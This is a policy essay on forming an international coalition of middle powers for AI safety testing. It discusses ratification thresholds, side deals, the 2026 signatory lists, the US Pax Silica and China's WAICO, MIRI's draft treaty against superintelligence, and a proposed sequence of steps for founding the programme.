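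The Kyoto Protocol shows how one country can hold up an agreement even when far fewer than all countries have to join. To take effect, the protocol needed ratification by 55 countries, including enough industrialised ones to account for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol couldn't reach the emissions threshold without Russia, which didn't ratify until late 2004. A safety programme may reasonably require certain kinds of member, such as three countries whose institutes can run hacking tests, but it should avoid a condition that only one country can satisfy.

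### Separate deals

Countries can still leave after a group has formed. In a full programme with access, each member nets 9.8. A country that left would lose its access but still receive 9 from the others' work. A private offer worth 1, with no duties attached, would therefore make leaving attractive, even though members' access is worth 4.8. If all ten countries accepted such offers, the joint work would stop and each would end up with 1.

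Some countries already have far better offers. The National describes a US–UAE working group on AI, which first met in April 2026, and a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Britain regained its pre-release testing in October through another separate arrangement. A frontier state may make deals like these simply because it finds one friendly government easier to deal with than ten, without intending any harm to the group.

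Members could agree that whenever a provider offers one of them access for safety testing, that member will ask the provider to offer the same terms to every other member that meets the security requirements. The rule should exempt existing arrangements. Britain wouldn't join if it first had to give up UK AISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the other members would gain more from reading UK AISI's results than from ending those agreements.

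Separate deals are tempting partly because middle powers want different things:

- **Chip suppliers** such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea want to protect their companies' sales. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that the Dutch and French governments oppose the MATCH Act, an American bill that would further limit what ASML can sell to Chinese customers. A Dutch government fighting that bill won't want a safety programme to add restrictions of its own.
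- **Large markets** such as India and Brazil can offer customers, and want good prices and room for their own companies.
- **Gulf investors** have money and energy, and mostly want chips and data centres.
- **Low-income states** such as Sierra Leone need training, computing time and better infrastructure before a frontier model is of much use to them.

These differences make a common negotiating position hard to write, but they also mean that members don't have to compete for the same benefit. The Netherlands could lend engineers for verification hardware and ask for pre-release testing, while Sierra Leone could report incidents and ask for training places. The members would still have to agree on what each contribution is worth.

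### Who signed what

In autumn 2026, governments could sign three international texts on AI, two on safety and one, the San Francisco Declaration, on supply chains. Government.nl and the President of the Republic of Finland list the signatories of the safety texts, and Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists those of the declaration.

| Text | Signatories | Frontier state among them | What it means for safety work |
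|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission at publication | None | Requests for testing, incident reporting and access for evaluators |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | 9 countries and 9 companies | None | Commitment to a common evaluation framework, without a budget |
| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November | 10 countries | United States | No commitment to test models or do safety research |

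Counting only the Call's original signatories, 29 countries signed at least one of the three texts, and none signed all three. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed the two safety texts, the Call and the Paris text. Australia, Singapore and the UAE signed the Call and the San Francisco Declaration, while Japan and Britain signed the Paris and San Francisco texts. Anews cites a Financial Times report that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission would probably sign the San Francisco text the following week. The Netherlands would then have signed all three.

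India and South Korea signed only the supply-chain text. Anyone designing a programme to include India's market or South Korea's memory chips can't assume that either government already shares its aims. But a missing signature is weak evidence of opposition. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes Britain's absence from the Call, yet Britain signed the Paris Declaration seven weeks later, and its prime minister had promised in a UN speech that Britain would lead on a global agreement.

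Signing also requires little of a country. Of the five countries on both safety lists, only Canada and the Netherlands have obvious influence in AI, through Cohere and ASML. Finland and Norway led the Call and could be good organisers, but a frontier state would notice their refusal to cooperate much less than Japan's.

### What Washington and Beijing offer

The San Francisco Declaration belongs to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the minerals, chips, energy and data centres that AI depends on. It began in December 2025 and had 26 signatories by late November 2026, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. A wider group of 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity in June, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

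In San Francisco, ten governments agreed to treat protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure as a shared task. They resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption in important sectors, supply chains, secure trade hubs, and security and resilience. The declaration refers to "super intelligence" throughout, with a footnote explaining that some participants mean artificial intelligence by this.

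Members can expect closer cooperation and perhaps easier trade. The text recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but it gives nobody a right to use or test a model. The signatories use "security" to mean protecting technology and infrastructure from thieves, spies and hostile governments. This overlaps with safety work on model theft, but a country could meet every commitment without checking whether a model deceives its users. A member that wanted safety research in the working groups could cite the original *Pax Silica Declaration*, which describes trustworthy systems as essential to mutual security.

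The American government has openly stated a different aim. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that the United States has to "ensure American-led systems are the global default".

China's offer is more concrete. In a speech in Shanghai in July, published as *Full text*, President Xi (2026) promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. That is 1,000 places a year, or ten per country if a hundred countries shared them equally. China would also develop AI application centres with six regional and political groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League, and help 30 countries use an AI system that warns of dangerous weather.

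The day before the speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives its purpose as promoting cooperation and steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". It plans to harmonise technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African and twelve Asian founders. By late November the membership had grown to 37.

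Xi said that AI must always remain under human control and called for early-warning and emergency systems, but he didn't make any of the benefits depend on safety work. Specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* disagree about his intentions. Xiaomeng Lu sees a subtle but meaningful shift towards taking the safety of the models themselves seriously, now that Chinese models are close to the frontier. Rebecca Arcesati doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment as safety researchers understand it. Kendra Schaefer describes WAICO as a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology, and expects it to appeal to those that can't afford American frontier models.

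Both offers therefore compete with a safety programme, because a government can accept them without lending evaluators or letting in inspectors. But neither provides research access to frontier models, so a safety programme could stand out by offering it. A programme could also ask the US or China to attach safety work to benefits they already give. For example, China could reserve some of its 5,000 places for evaluators, and the Pax Silica group on security and resilience could run joint tests of whether AI agents can break into a port's computers.

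Some countries accept benefits from both sides. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO. The Standard reports that within days of signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister discussed AI in healthcare and manufacturing with Chinese leaders.

Washington may try to stop this. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that would tell the 35 signatories of the AI opportunity declaration that they can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". WAICO is the obvious target, but the draft doesn't name China, and Brookings notes that it could also cover a project that middle powers set up among themselves. Reuters couldn't establish whether officials would send the letter.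 Anyone setting up a new safety programme should still expect its members to ask whether they would lose their place in Pax Silica by joining.

### A US-led club, a middle-power bloc or a UN body

Governments could build a larger membership in three main ways. The quickest would be to add safety research to an American-led club such as Pax Silica, which already has members and plans for working groups. The United States can offer members a valuable benefit and exclude outsiders from it. Requiring each member to fund or staff some joint testing would take much less negotiation than a new treaty.

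The main weakness is that the members would depend on a government that hasn't shown much interest in the bargain. A club whose benefits come from one state has little protection against another suspension like the one in June 2026. 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times, notes that some EU members already worry about losing the freedom to set their own technology rules. An American club would also leave out China, the other main frontier state, which its members couldn't simply ignore. By The Standard's account of official data, China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals.

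Countries in a middle-power bloc would first agree among themselves and then bargain with Washington and Beijing. Their best argument is that the frontier states need middle powers too. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, optics, wafers and memory chips that American companies can't easily replace. A frontier state may refuse one country's request for research access, but it would find it harder to refuse the whole group. The bloc could also survive if either frontier state withdrew, since it would still have its own testing programme and a relationship with the other.

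Brookings favours a version of this that works inside Pax Silica where interests agree and alongside it elsewhere. It warns against using chip supplies as a threat, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. It expects some American reaction in any case, such as new conditions on chip licences or pressure through military alliances. This could hurt Japan badly, for example, because its national project to build AI for robots and factories plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which remain subject to American export law.

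The bloc's main weakness is disunity. France at first opposed the EU's joining Pax Silica, and EU governments still compete over who will host computing centres and whose national company will lead. If they can't agree on where to put the centres, they will struggle to refuse a generous American offer to preserve a common position. The bloc also has no frontier model to share with its members until a provider agrees to terms.

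A universal body under the UN would avoid making countries choose sides. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, argued for one at WAICO's launch, saying, "Every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). AI's risks cross borders, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* argues that regulation by single countries or regions can't constrain them effectively. The UN could build on the scientific panel on AI and the regular global dialogue on AI governance that the General Assembly has decided to create.

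The main weakness of a universal agreement is that, as with Barrett's climate treaties, it would probably require very little of its members, because governments have different priorities and levels of development. Universal membership also removes the incentive this bargain depends on, because a provider can't reserve access for members if every country belongs. The UN body would have to tie access to particular duties instead, such as reporting incidents or hosting evaluators, and its members would argue over each one. The UN body seems better suited to things that should reach everyone, such as security warnings and shared definitions, than to deciding which institute may test an unreleased model.

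### Coalitions that penalise outsiders

Some researchers think rewards won't be enough because they worry about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. If one project could put everyone at risk, a country that stays outside an agreement is a danger as well as a free-rider. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence until someone can build it safely.

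Members would gather their advanced chips in monitored clusters, and others would check how the chips were used. In return, members could use the coalition's computers for socially beneficial applications, and poorer members would get technical help and a discount on the costs. Countries outside the coalition would lose access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Members would also refuse to import AI services from those countries, so that companies couldn't profit by moving somewhere with looser rules. A country that seemed to be building superintelligence would face sanctions first, then cyberattacks on the project, and finally the seizure or destruction of its hardware.

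The team argues that this could work without every country, because so few companies can make the necessary chips. American companies design nearly all advanced AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make them with lithography machines from the Netherlands. But the argument depends on the United States and China joining early. It also weakens as researchers find ways to train capable models with fewer chips, which the team gives as a reason to start soon.

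A second design could begin without the cooperation of either superpower. The researchers who want middle powers to restrain AI development rather than join it propose a binding agreement among them to prevent superintelligence. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of AI services from them. Penalties would rise through sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation. The researchers argue that middle powers would otherwise have to ally with whichever superpower seems likely to win and hope that it respects their independence afterwards.

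An embargo is hard to threaten credibly against the United States. If Washington ignored the agreement, Japan and Germany would have to cut trade with one of their most important partners and, in Japan's case, its main military ally. Unlike Nordhaus's small tariffs, an embargo would do enormous damage to both sides. American officials would know that, so the threat probably wouldn't change their course. The penalty in MIRI's version is more believable because the coalition would include the countries that control the chips, but those countries would first have to want a halt.

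A research programme doesn't need penalties on this scale, since staying out of joint testing doesn't endanger the world. Two details of MIRI's draft are still useful. The founding members would pay most of the monitoring costs at the start, when they are highest, which makes it cheaper for small countries to join later. A country that wants to leave would first have to complete a year of duties, which in a research programme could include deleting confidential test data and closing accounts on restricted models.

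### A workable order of steps

The middle-power route seems the best place to start, provided that the first group is small and doesn't ask anyone to leave Pax Silica or WAICO. It could proceed in this order:

1. **Form a founding group.** The eight countries in the international testing network other than the United States are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. They have worked together before, and all except South Korea signed the Call or the Paris Declaration. The agreement would take effect when any six had ratified. With a 90 percent chance for each, that would happen about 96 percent of the time, against 43 percent if all eight had to ratify.
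2. **Begin with work that needs no permission.** The founders could test open-weight models in their own languages and share incident reports while they negotiate access together. Each country would get some return even if the talks with developers failed.
3. **Publish the accession terms.** A new member would see the duties, the security rules for each kind of access and the list of contributions it could choose from before it applied. The existing members would have to decide within a fixed time, such as 90 days, and could refuse only for reasons stated in the terms.
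4. **Give late joiners real votes.** A country would have a full vote from the day it joined on everything except breaches that happened earlier. Decisions would need two-thirds of the members.
5. **Offer the frontier states a place.** They would take part from the first access talks onwards, but the programme wouldn't need either of them to begin.

In the third step, governments have a reason to wait if joining later costs no more than joining first, but a large late fee would defeat the purpose of offering access. In the illustration, the seventh country gains only 0.8 by joining, so any fee above that would keep it out. The programme could reward founders at no cost to latecomers, for example by letting founders host the first testing centres.

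The voting rule is meant to reassure countries such as Indonesia or Brazil that they wouldn't be accepting someone else's rules. If the six founders that brought the agreement into force admitted four more members, a two-thirds majority would take seven votes. The founders couldn't pass anything alone, and the four newcomers could block a decision by voting together. Votes on who may hold dangerous test material should be an exception and could require the consent of the countries that host it, because those countries would suffer most from a leak.

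Britain could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to recruit countries beyond the first eight. The G20 includes India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, as well as both frontier states. A Brazilian minister is more likely to consider an agreement that six countries have already put into practice than an untested proposal.

The United States and China would each have a provider's seat. They could speak on any subject and help set the security rules for their own companies' models, but they couldn't veto a new member or stop the others from publishing a result. Either could become a full member by letting the other members' institutes test its companies' models on agreed terms. Each would sign its own access agreement, so a quarrel between them, or a refusal by one, wouldn't end the programme's work with the other.

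Neither government would hand over a restricted model if it thought the other could learn how the model worked. The programme would therefore need separate staff, rooms and records for each provider's confidential material. The two governments could still share work that reveals little confidential information, such as common definitions of an incident or tests of open-weight models. If only one of them joined, the members could still test the other's open-weight models without permission.
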